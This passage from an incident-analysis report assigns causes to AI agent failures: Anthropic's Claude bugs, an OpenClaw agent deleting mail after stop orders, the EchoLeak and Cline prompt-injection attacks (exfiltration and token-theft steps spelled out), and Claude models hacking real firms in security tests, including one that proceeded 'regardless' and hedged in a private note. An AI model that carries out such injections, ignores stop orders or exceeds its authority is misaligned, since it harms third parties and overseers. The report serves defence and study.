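In 2025 the company relied on evaluations that were too noisy to show the decline. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so occasional corrupted tokens may not change a test score. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine-looking change in traffic.

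InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a criticism by the programmer Mike Hearn, who noticed that Anthropic seemed to have no unit tests for the faulty calculation and that it proposed more evaluations as the remedy. The criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because the same operation gave correct results on an ordinary processor. An automatic test comparing the two results could have caught the bug, but only if it used one of the batch sizes that triggered it.

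The memory bug of 2026 got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Many employees were also using different builds from the public. After finding the bug, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

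Users supplied much of the missing evidence. In its status page post *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. The 2026 postmortem also credits people who posted reproducible examples.

### What the rollbacks established

Undoing a change is close to the replacement test, because Anthropic could restore the earlier version of one part and check whether the problem went away. The clearest example was the prompt experiment, which resembled xAI's ablations of Grok's instructions, but Anthropic, unlike xAI, published a figure for the effect.

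Even so, some of the causes remain uncertain. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug in Sonnet 4, so it does not know whether the bug affected that model, but it rolled back the model's software as a precaution. Anthropic's account also changed during its investigation. On 9 September 2025 it listed two bugs and called both resolved. The postmortem eight days later described three, and dated the full routing fix to 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and 18 September on Bedrock.

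Anthropic has an interest in explanations that don't blame its models, but it also admitted to weak tests and a bad product decision, and Laurenzo's files support its description of the symptoms. Its causal claims are more credible than those in any of the earlier cases, mainly because it describes particular changes and what happened when it reversed them.

Willison (2026) concludes that the harness was to blame, not the models. That is accurate, but the changes to the harness had different origins. The three bugs of 2025 and the memory bug were software faults. The length limits were a flawed specification, because the instruction reached the model as written and following it made the model's work worse. The effort setting worked as Anthropic intended, so none of the four labels fits it, as with Replit's shared database.

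Users could have raised the effort setting themselves, and Anthropic added several notices to remind them. They had no comparable remedy for the bugs or the length limits, because they had no warning of either. Anthropic could have guarded against those most easily, by running a wider set of tests, releasing changes gradually and having staff use the same version as customers.

Both postmortems therefore count as hits, although the compiler bug alone might not. The label "software fault" predicts the compiler's maintainers, but Anthropic could protect its users sooner by switching to an exact, slightly less efficient method of finding the most likely tokens. As with Grok, these hits are also easy because nearly every label predicts the same company. The distinction mattered much more inside Anthropic, because months of retraining would not have fixed any of these problems.

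### The OpenClaw deletion

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and can operate services such as email. Its creator has called it unfinished, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had tried it for weeks on a small test inbox. In February 2026 she used it on her real inbox, telling it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved.

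The agent started deleting. Willison transcribes a screenshot in which Yue asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, tells it a minute later not to do that, and twice orders it to stop by 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one it had marked as the "nuclear option". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer to end it there. Goldman (2026) reports that she later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

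Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues count more than 200 deleted emails, Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete. The command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where mail services usually keep them for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

Yue believes that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that compaction removed her instruction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the harness has a model summarize the earlier conversation, and the agent continues from the summary. The agent no longer sees anything the summary omits.

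The test inbox could not have revealed the problem if it was too small to trigger compaction. Weeks of good behaviour there made Yue confident in the agent but gave no evidence about how it would behave after compaction. Similarly, Anthropic's tests gave little evidence about sessions that had been idle for an hour.

### Where the instruction was lost

OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), another automated entry, describes a malfunction in which the agent ignored Yue's safety rule. By Yue's account, the model no longer had the rule, so it could not have ignored it. The same may have happened with Replit's freeze order.

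Her account may also be wrong. CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, notes that nothing independently confirms the role of compaction and that Yue's exact set-up is unknown. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find in the agent's instruction files. She said she might have missed one and had not worked that part out.

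Even if compaction did remove the instruction, the label depends on which step removed it. The session's records would distinguish these possibilities:

| What the records might show | Origin | Party the label predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The harness accidentally cut off the instruction before a model wrote the summary | Software fault | OpenClaw's maintainers |
| The prompt for the summary did not ask for standing orders, and most models omit them | Flawed specification | OpenClaw's maintainers |
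| The model had the instruction and a sound prompt, but omitted what most models keep | Flawed learned generalisation | The model's developer |
| The summary contained the instruction and the agent broke it | Flawed learned generalisation | The model's developer |
| A leftover line told the agent to act on its own initiative | Flawed specification | Whoever wrote the line |

An investigator would first check whether the summary contains the instruction. If it doesn't, the text that was given to the model to summarize shows whether the harness or the model dropped it. The investigator would then resample, which means running a model again from a chosen point in the recorded session. Having the same model write the summary 20 times would show how often it omits the instruction, and giving the same text to other models would show whether that rate is unusual. The investigator would then put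 the instruction back into the summary and let the agent choose its next action again. If the agent still deleted the emails, losing the instruction was not a but-for cause of the deletion.

OpenClaw ran on Yue's own machine, so she may be best placed to do this. In the Replit and Kiro cases, the companies held the comparable records.

When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 30 repeated sessions, which puts its harm rate in that set-up below about 11%. The incident is not among the 12 that no model repeated, so at least one other model they tried did cause the harm. Compaction therefore does not lead every model to delete mail. This is some indirect evidence that a careful model would have paused before a bulk deletion, especially one it had itself called nuclear.

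The OpenClaw case provisionally has two labels, because the public record does not rule out either. If Yue is right about compaction, that suggests a software fault, since OpenClaw's makers presumably did not intend their harness to lose a user's orders. If the request for a summary was adequate but the model left the order out, or if the model began a mass deletion that nobody had asked for, the label is flawed learned generalisation.

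### A rule in text and a rule in code

According to 3DTested's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the contents of OpenClaw's memory file survive compaction, so Yue could have kept the instruction by saving it there. That would have helped only if the agent obeyed it. Giving the agent permission to read mail but not delete it would have been safer. The agent could still have made its suggestions, but no summary, leftover instruction or model error could have led it to delete mail.

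The difference grows with the length of the session. Suppose each summary preserves a given instruction 95% of the time (an invented figure). The instruction then has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries. A permission that the mail service enforces doesn't depend on the summaries.

OpenClaw's maintainers could have protected everyone who uses the agent. They could have copied a user's standing orders word for word into the agent's input after each compaction, or required approval for every bulk deletion unless the user turned that off. They could also have made stop orders reliable. CoClaw notes that OpenClaw already treated stopping and approval as separate functions, but both failed in Yue's account. A stop order sent to the model as one more message works only if the model reads it in time and complies. A reliable one has to act in the harness, which should recognise the order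 and end the running process before consulting the model. This would have limited the damage in Yue's case but not prevented it, because she noticed only after the agent had begun.

The model's developer could train models to keep constraints when they summarise and to ask before deleting in bulk, though training would be the slower fix here too.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues support measures that don't depend on the model's memory. When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, the five models tested caused no harm in 135 sessions across several kinds of incident. Confirmation can slow the work. GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation, against 94 of 234 without any defence. However, the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation, and the two groups of sessions contained different tasks.

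Under the scoring rule, Yue could have prevented the failure most easily, because limiting the agent's access to mail only takes a change of settings. She had reason to consider it because she was giving a new and unfinished tool access to an inbox she cared about. Neither label identifies the user as the one who could have prevented the failure, so the case counts as a miss. As with Replit, the rule places a heavy burden on the customer. If we instead choose the maintainers, because one change by them would protect all their users, "software fault" identifies the right party and "flawed learned generalisation" does not. The score would then depend on which label the missing session records supported.

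Read-only access would have been enough while Yue wanted suggestions, but she presumably meant to let the agent delete messages eventually. At that stage, the harness could show her a list of messages, record her approval, and then let the agent delete only those messages. This limit would hold even if the agent lost the entire earlier conversation.

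## Attacks through text the agent reads: EchoLeak and the Cline compromise

In a prompt injection, a stranger hides an instruction in something the agent will read. This differs from the OpenClaw case, where the agent apparently lost an instruction from its user. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract a company's data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. In February 2026 an unknown person published an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline. Cline's makers had let strangers' bug reports reach an agent with command-line access. Few people would dispute that both cases were adversarial compromises, but it is an open question whether we can tell from that label who could have prevented the harm.

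### Why models confuse data with instructions

When an agent summarises an email, the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. Markers label each stretch of text with a role, such as user or tool output, and developers train models not to follow instructions in outside material. But nothing in the model's design enforces this distinction.

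In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop the older attack completely by sending their own commands and the form's contents to the database separately. He argues that language models allow no such fix, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with fewer powers can trick it into using its own.

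Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this confusion inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise the role of a piece of text. They trained it on identical passages of web text wrapped in the markers for each of five roles, so that it could not learn from style. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The probe gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That average was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers, when the probability of user text was only 2%. The model's internal representation of the text's role followed its style rather than its marker.

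The same measurement predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. This is only a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also experimented with attacks that imitate the model's reasoning. When they reworded the fake reasoning to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They argue that models which resist injections often do so by recognising familiar attacks, which gives little protection against new wording.

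This affects the choice of label because the replacement test compares a model with other competent models. If they all share a weakness, an attack that exploits it does not show that one developer trained its model badly.

### One email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mail, files and chats. Outsiders cannot query it, but they can email an employee. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how Aim's researchers exploited this access. They wrote an email instructing its reader to put the most sensitive information available into the web address of an image. If an employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files and follow the email's instructions. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it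 would send the sensitive information to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

The attack needed a series of weaknesses:

| Weakness | Party in control | What would have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot combined strangers' mail with internal files | Microsoft | Leaving outside mail out of answers unless the user asks for it |
| The detector for hostile instructions missed ones that seemed to address a human | Microsoft | Better training of the detector, with no guarantee |
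| The model followed instructions in an email | OpenAI, which made the model | Further training, with no guarantee |
| The filter for outside links missed a less common way of writing them | Microsoft | Covering every format that the chat window displays |
| The chat window loaded images automatically | Microsoft | Asking first, or showing no outside images |
| The list of approved image sources included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address | Microsoft | Restricting that service or removing it from the list |

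Microsoft controlled five of the six and its customers controlled none, since Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack. Customers could perhaps have limited the loss by labelling sensitive files and preventing Copilot from summarising them (Microsoft, 2025).

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) use public information to work out which defences would have stopped which steps of the attack, but they did not reproduce it. They contradict themselves on one point. They write that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, but in their table they rate defaulting to internal sources as failing to stop the automatic leak. The first claim is more convincing, because the model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives. However, the measure would make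 Copilot less useful to the many employees who want it to read mail from customers.

Aim reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs by April, finished a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it and customers did not need to act. Microsoft has not published a full account of the fix. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked type of link from outside content.

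The company that holds the logs says nobody exploited the flaw. That is plausible, because Aim found the flaw first and kept it private, but outsiders can't check it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to a customer. This report doesn't count it as an incident either, for the same reason. We can still use it to test the label by asking who could have prevented the harm a real attacker would have caused.

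### A bug report to Cline

Cline's code is hosted publicly on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an issue. In December 2025 the maintainers added an automated job that ran Claude Code on each new issue to analyse it and reply. The job used Anthropic's component for running Claude Code on GitHub's servers. By default, only people with permission to change a project's code can trigger this component, but the maintainers let anyone trigger it and let the agent run any command.

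*Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026), explains that the job pasted each issue's title into the same prompt as Cline's own instructions. A stranger's text therefore reached the model directly, whereas Copilot had to retrieve the hostile email first. A title that asked the agent to install software could make it run the attacker's program. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and the model, Claude Opus 4.5, complied every time.

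The job that handled issues held no credentials for publishing Cline. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published a test version every night. The attacker's program could replace the legitimate files in the cache with altered ones. When the nightly job loaded the altered files, they could copy its publishing tokens, which also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

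The dates come from Khan's disclosure, Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) and an investigation of GitHub's public archives, Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent that handles issues |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan emails a Cline developer, then messages the chief executive |
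| 28 January | Someone opens an issue with hostile instructions in its title |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes. Cline removes the job within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous writer tells Khan that stolen tokens still work, and Khan passes this on to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every old token |
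| 17 February | Somebody uses an old token to publish version 2.3.0 |

The archives show that the hostile issue was posted 12 days before Khan's article, so the article can't have given the attacker the idea. Bargury found that the issue's title copied wording from Khan's test copy of the project, which Khan had left public. He thinks the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's activity on GitHub.

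No public record traces the stolen token from the hostile issue to the release. The evidence for that link is the copied wording, failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like tampering, and the anonymous message. Together they make a strong circumstantial case, and Cline's account describes the same route.

### The token that stayed active

Cline replaced its tokens for two stores that distribute its editor extension. At npm, the registry that distributes its command-line version, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which listed none as active but did not show the exposed one. Trying the old token once would have revealed the mistake, and the message of 10 February gave Cline a specific reason to try it. Cline later admitted to Khan that it should have investigated more carefully.

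Version 2.3.0 went up at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later. StepSecurity, a firm that monitors software packages, had flagged the bad version 14 minutes after it went up. The firm counted about 4,000 downloads, which is plausible given another firm's estimate, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, of about 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours. Some of the downloads would have been by automated systems rather than people.

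The Cline compromise counts as an incident because people received a powerful agent they had not asked for and had to remove it, even though Cline calls the added software benign and the database entry reports no evidence that users' data was exposed. If we assume, purely for illustration, that half of the downloads reached a person and that each person spent ten minutes removing the agent, the clean-up took about 330 hours. Someone with worse intentions could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole passwords.

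### Measures open to four parties

Cline, Anthropic, GitHub and npm could each have interrupted the attack. GitHub owns npm, but hosting code and distributing packages are separate roles.

| Party | Measures | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | Take away the agent's ability to run commands; stop the publishing job from using the shared cache | Minutes |
| Cline | Read security reports; test that old tokens no longer work | Hours, plus continuing attention |
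| Cline | Publish nightly versions under a separate package name with its own token | Days |
| Anthropic, as maker of the component | Refuse to run commands for strangers; correct the example set-up | Days to weeks |
| GitHub, as code host | Keep files from jobs that strangers can trigger out of the cache that publishing jobs use | Probably months |
| npm, as package registry | Show every token that can publish a package; hold releases that arrive by an unusual route | Probably weeks to months |

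Anthropic's *Security* (2025), a page in the component's documentation, had already warned by October 2025 that the setting Cline changed was risky, and advised using it only for jobs with "extremely limited permissions". Its example was a job that could only edit issues on GitHub. Cline's job came close, since it could edit issues but only read the code. A careful reader could have followed the warning and still been exposed, because the danger came from the command line and the cache, which a list of GitHub permissions doesn't cover.

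Anthropic also undermined its own warning. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that Anthropic's official example for handling issues used the risky setting, with a comment that the job required it if outsiders were to open issues. RyotaK reported this on 17 January, and Anthropic made several rounds of fixes between February and April, including hiding the job's public summary and removing secrets from the programs that Claude Code starts. These changes make it harder to steal secrets from the job itself, but they would probably not have protected Cline, whose attacker only needed to run a program and alter the cache.

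According to Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, more than 12,000 public workflows use Anthropic's component. A safer design would protect many projects at once, which is a reason to place more of the burden on Anthropic. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code instead makes users responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them. That advice is of little use for a job that runs unattended whenever a stranger files a bug report.

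GitHub had recently made the attack easier. Until November 2025, it cleared overfull caches once a day. It then began removing old files as soon as a cache exceeded its limit, so an attacker could replace them within minutes. The underlying problem was that jobs with very different levels of trust already shared one cache.

The release looked suspicious on npm. StepSecurity shows that Cline's legitimate releases carried a cryptographic record linking them to the project's source, whereas version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* reports that its scanner detected the same two signs. If outside firms could detect these signs automatically, npm could have held the release until a maintainer confirmed it. Some honest projects also change how they publish, so such holds would occasionally delay a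 legitimate release.

### The attacker and the other causes

Copilot would have leaked nothing without the hostile email, and, if the reconstruction is right, nobody would have stolen Cline's token without the hostile issue. The attacker is therefore a but-for cause in both cases, but never the only cause, because every compromise also needs a vulnerability in the system.

In EchoLeak, a link filter that covered every format would also have stopped the leak. The filter was ordinary code that didn't do what Microsoft intended, so software fault is a sound second label. Restricting the Teams service would have prevented the automatic version of the attack, but an attacker could still have shown the employee a link and relied on them to click it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the public vulnerability record, shows that Microsoft classified EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements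 in output, which describes a defect in its product and doesn't mention the attacker.

For Cline, several changes pass the test:

- If the model had treated the title only as a description of a bug, it would not have run the attacker's program.
- If the agent had been unable to run commands, a confused model could not have started the program either.
- If Cline had acted on the report of 1 January, the job would have been gone before the hostile issue arrived 27 days later.
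- If Cline had deleted the right token on 9 February, nobody could have used it on 17 February.

These causes differ in how well they fit the four origins. The surviving token counts as a software fault because Cline meant to revoke it and the settings did not match that intention. The agent's access to a command line was deliberate, so it belongs with the excess permissions that the four origins leave out. The unread reports were a failure of assurance, which doesn't fit any of the origins either.

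The over-trusting model is the hardest to classify. Khan tested only one model, so his tests do not show whether others would have resisted. When Ye and colleagues hid a simple fake command in a web page, most of the models they tested followed it in at most 2% of attempts, though gpt-oss-20b followed it in 26%. Those models came from OpenAI, and they received the command as tool output, whereas Cline's prompt mixed the stranger's title with the maintainers' instructions, which is a harder case. Someone could settle this by giving Cline's prompt and the archived title to a range of models. Until then, flawed learned generalisation remains possible but has too little support to count as a third label.

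Stopping this attacker would also have been less likely to prevent the compromise than fixing any of these defects, because another attacker might well have found Cline's job. The job was open to anybody for 50 days, and security researchers had already described the pattern in public. Bargury found that the account behind the hostile issue had attacked a repository of the software company New Relic a day earlier, and that other accounts were trying similar attacks there.

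### How much the adversarial label helps

A sceptic could argue that "adversarial" is the easiest of the four labels to assign and the least useful for prevention. It was easy to assign for Cline. Bargury used public archives to publish his reconstruction two days after the unauthorised release, even though somebody had deleted the hostile issue. By contrast, nobody outside Amazon can yet determine the origin of the Kiro outage. Hostile text is unusually good evidence because its purpose is obvious from reading it, whereas nobody can tell from a deleted database alone whether the model disobeyed an instruction or never received it.

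But these attacks are easy to classify only if someone finds the text the agent read. Aim's email also told Copilot never to mention the email. An employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the company might have learned of the leak much later, without knowing that an assistant was involved. An investigator might then have blamed the employee or a stolen password. Successful attacks of this type could be among the hardest failures to classify.

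The second half of the complaint is stronger. Knowing that an attack occurred doesn't tell an engineer which defect to repair, and the best repairs for Copilot and Cline had little in common. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. If the label were enough to guide prevention, those earlier cases should have prevented this one. Microsoft had learned from them, since its link filter was meant to stop this kind of leak, but the filter was incomplete. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed and repaired another injection flaw that could let an outsider obtain information from Copilot.

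The best reply is that the label identifies a channel to close. As Willison describes the pattern, the attack requires access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them stops it. An investigator who knows that a failure was adversarial can find out who controls each of these conditions.

That reply needs amending, because closing the channel through which hostile text enters is often the wrong fix. A mail assistant has to read mail, and a bug tracker has to accept reports from strangers. Microsoft (2025) explains that the company's approach does not depend on blocking every injection and that it also blocks known ways for data to leave. For agents that act, David C passes on the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, Cline's agent could have read the stranger's issue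 but could not have run commands inside Cline's automated jobs, because the stranger had no privilege to do so.

The label also helps us estimate the probability P in Judge Hand's formula, because accidents happen at some rate, while an attacker can keep trying until something works. If a detector stops 95% of hostile emails (an invented figure), a single email has a 5% chance of getting through, but an attacker who sends 50 differently worded ones has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. This label therefore implies, as no other origin label does, that a measure that makes accidents rare may be nearly worthless against attacks and that a fixed limit on what the agent can do justifies a much greater burden.

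The sceptic is right that the label doesn't identify a particular defect. But it is useful even before anyone has worked out the details of the attack, because it gives the people responsible for a system a reason to prefer fixed limits on what the agent can do over measures that only make an attack less likely to succeed.

### Scoring EchoLeak and Cline

For a compromise, the scoring rule predicts that the party controlling the channel the attacker used could have prevented it. In EchoLeak, Microsoft decided that Copilot would read outside mail and controlled how data could leave. Customers had no setting that would have prevented the attack, and further training by OpenAI would have been slow and uncertain. Microsoft's own filter shows that it had warning. The case is a hit for both labels, though it should not be counted as a real incident. It is a fairly easy hit because Microsoft owned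 most of the layers, but an investigator who blamed the model would have wrongly gone to OpenAI.

The classification also identifies who could have prevented the Cline compromise. Cline chose to let strangers trigger the agent and gave it a command line, and could have reversed either decision in minutes. The second label, software fault, also points to Cline, because Cline was responsible for revoking its token.

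In the Replit and PocketOS cases, there was a good argument for choosing a supplier that could protect all its customers at once over a customer that could change a setting. Here that supplier would be Anthropic, but the argument is weaker because Cline builds coding agents and had a detailed private report of the flaw from 1 January, whereas the example set-up was first reported to Anthropic on 17 January. Khan could have kept his test copy private without losing anything. That might have delayed the attack, but it would not have fixed the flaw, and he had already reported it to the maintainers, who could fix it.

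## Anthropic's reclassified security-test incidents

Between January and July 2026, four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that Anthropic believed were sealed off from the internet. Unlike in the Cline case, nobody attacked these agents. Anthropic had the full session logs, the models' written reasoning and the models themselves, all of which investigators of the Replit and Kiro cases lacked, but it still changed its mind about the origin of the failures. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Six weeks later, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment, which it named biased reasoning and recklessness.

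### How the tests reached real companies

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine belonging to an invented company and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what they could do. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own runs and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, in logs the first search had missed.

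| Model | How the exercise led outside | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag, and the invented company shared its name with a real one | Copied the real company's user records and, in one run, deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document told the invented company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Published a malicious package under that name, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security firm's database |
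| An unreleased research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Searched nearby addresses and broke into a company's application |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an unrelated organisation's machine and read one person's private information |

### Three candidate origins

Irregular's environments had live internet access, and neither company knew it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two. The open access was a software fault and clearly a but-for cause, because the models could use it without hacking their way out.

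Anthropic's prompt was also defective. It falsely told every model that it had no internet access, and it didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. The statement about internet access was false only because the software fault left the network unsealed. The missing limits would have been a flaw in the specification however Irregular had set up the network.

The models' dispositions are the remaining candidate. Training may have left the models inclined to keep pursuing a task and to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, which would be a flawed learned generalisation.

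In July Anthropic mostly blamed the network and the prompt, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In September the company said it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", which was the same mistake as taking the Replit agent's confession at face value. The later diagnosis is more credible in one respect, because it counts against Anthropic's own product.

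The September assessment still calls the configuration error the proximate cause and says the incidents would not have happened in an isolated environment, but Anthropic's view of the models' mistake changed. If a sensible agent with the same prompt would also have believed it was in a simulation, the network and the prompt are enough to explain the harm; otherwise, the models were defective too.

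### Bad reasoning or trust in the prompt

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its session. Early on, it noticed that PyPI's bot protection looked like the real internet. It then wrote that uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but dismissed that concern in the same passage. It did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities behind its connections, and it took a system date in 2026 as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

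Anthropic tested whether the model could interpret such evidence properly by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the session, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly called such evidence real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

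Part of this gap is justified, because the original model had read a prompt that denied internet access, and the copies, without the earlier context, presumably had not. Someone who knows a fire drill is under way will reasonably assume that a fire engine outside is part of it. The copies were also asked directly, whereas the original had to raise the question itself. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a bad prompt from that of a bad disposition.

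Enough evidence should still outweigh a model's trust in its prompt. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the internet being simulated, and each new observation is three times as likely if the internet is real. After five independent observations, the model should assign a probability of about 71% to the internet being real. Mythos 5 had many more than five observations, although they were not all independent.

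Anthropic paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers saying they might peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to uploading the package, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. The prompt can't explain this decline, because it stayed the same while the model saw more evidence that it was on the real internet.

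The harness may have contributed, since the admissions almost disappeared after the session's first compaction and returned to about 40% after the second. The summaries may have carried forward a false belief or dropped it, whereas in the OpenClaw case a summary may have lost an instruction.

When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic's researchers also asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced what it was doing only 7% of the time. It admitted possible harm more often in a note that it was told the operators would not read (27% versus 13%). Anthropic treats that difference as suggestive evidence of dishonesty, not proof.

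### Changing the evidence and replaying the action

Resampling is a more direct way to test causes. The researchers edited something the model had just read, let it continue, and counted how often it still took the harmful action. Everything before the edit stayed the same, so apart from chance, any difference in the rate came from the edit. The result also doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its behavior.

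Anthropic replayed the run from action 58, when Mythos 5 was exploring the network, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to uploading the package. It added details, such as certificate information, that made the surroundings look more real or more fake. At action 67, realistic details raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays whichever details it saw. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of replays. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

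This is strong evidence against the July explanation. If the model had gone ahead only because it believed the prompt, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

However, a model can write that a target might be real and still think it unlikely. Anthropic therefore inserted one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. At this point in the session, both the prompt and the model's disposition pass the but-for test, because a truthful statement would have stopped even Mythos 5 from using the real registry, and a more careful model would have stopped on the weaker evidence.

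The researchers also tried a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task. Its effect depended on how recently the model had read it:

| Model turns between the reminder and the replayed action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The effect suggests that a rule given at the start of a session with 1,881 actions could become much less effective as the session goes on. The experiment did not test such a rule, because the model read the reminder after it had already chosen its plan. A limit stated at the start might have kept it from choosing that plan.

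In July Anthropic thought clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. Its later simulations make this doubtful for Mythos 5. The exercises in them could be solved only by going outside the stated limits, and the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That rate probably exaggerates the danger, because the program running the simulations is designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the model was right when it concluded that the setting was fake.

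### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Unlike Mythos 5, which said it believed it was in a simulation, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the site was reachable. When Anthropic asked the model whether it was authorised, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

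Anthropic replayed parts of this session with different additions:

| Addition | Reading only | Writing, bypassing logins or scanning | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

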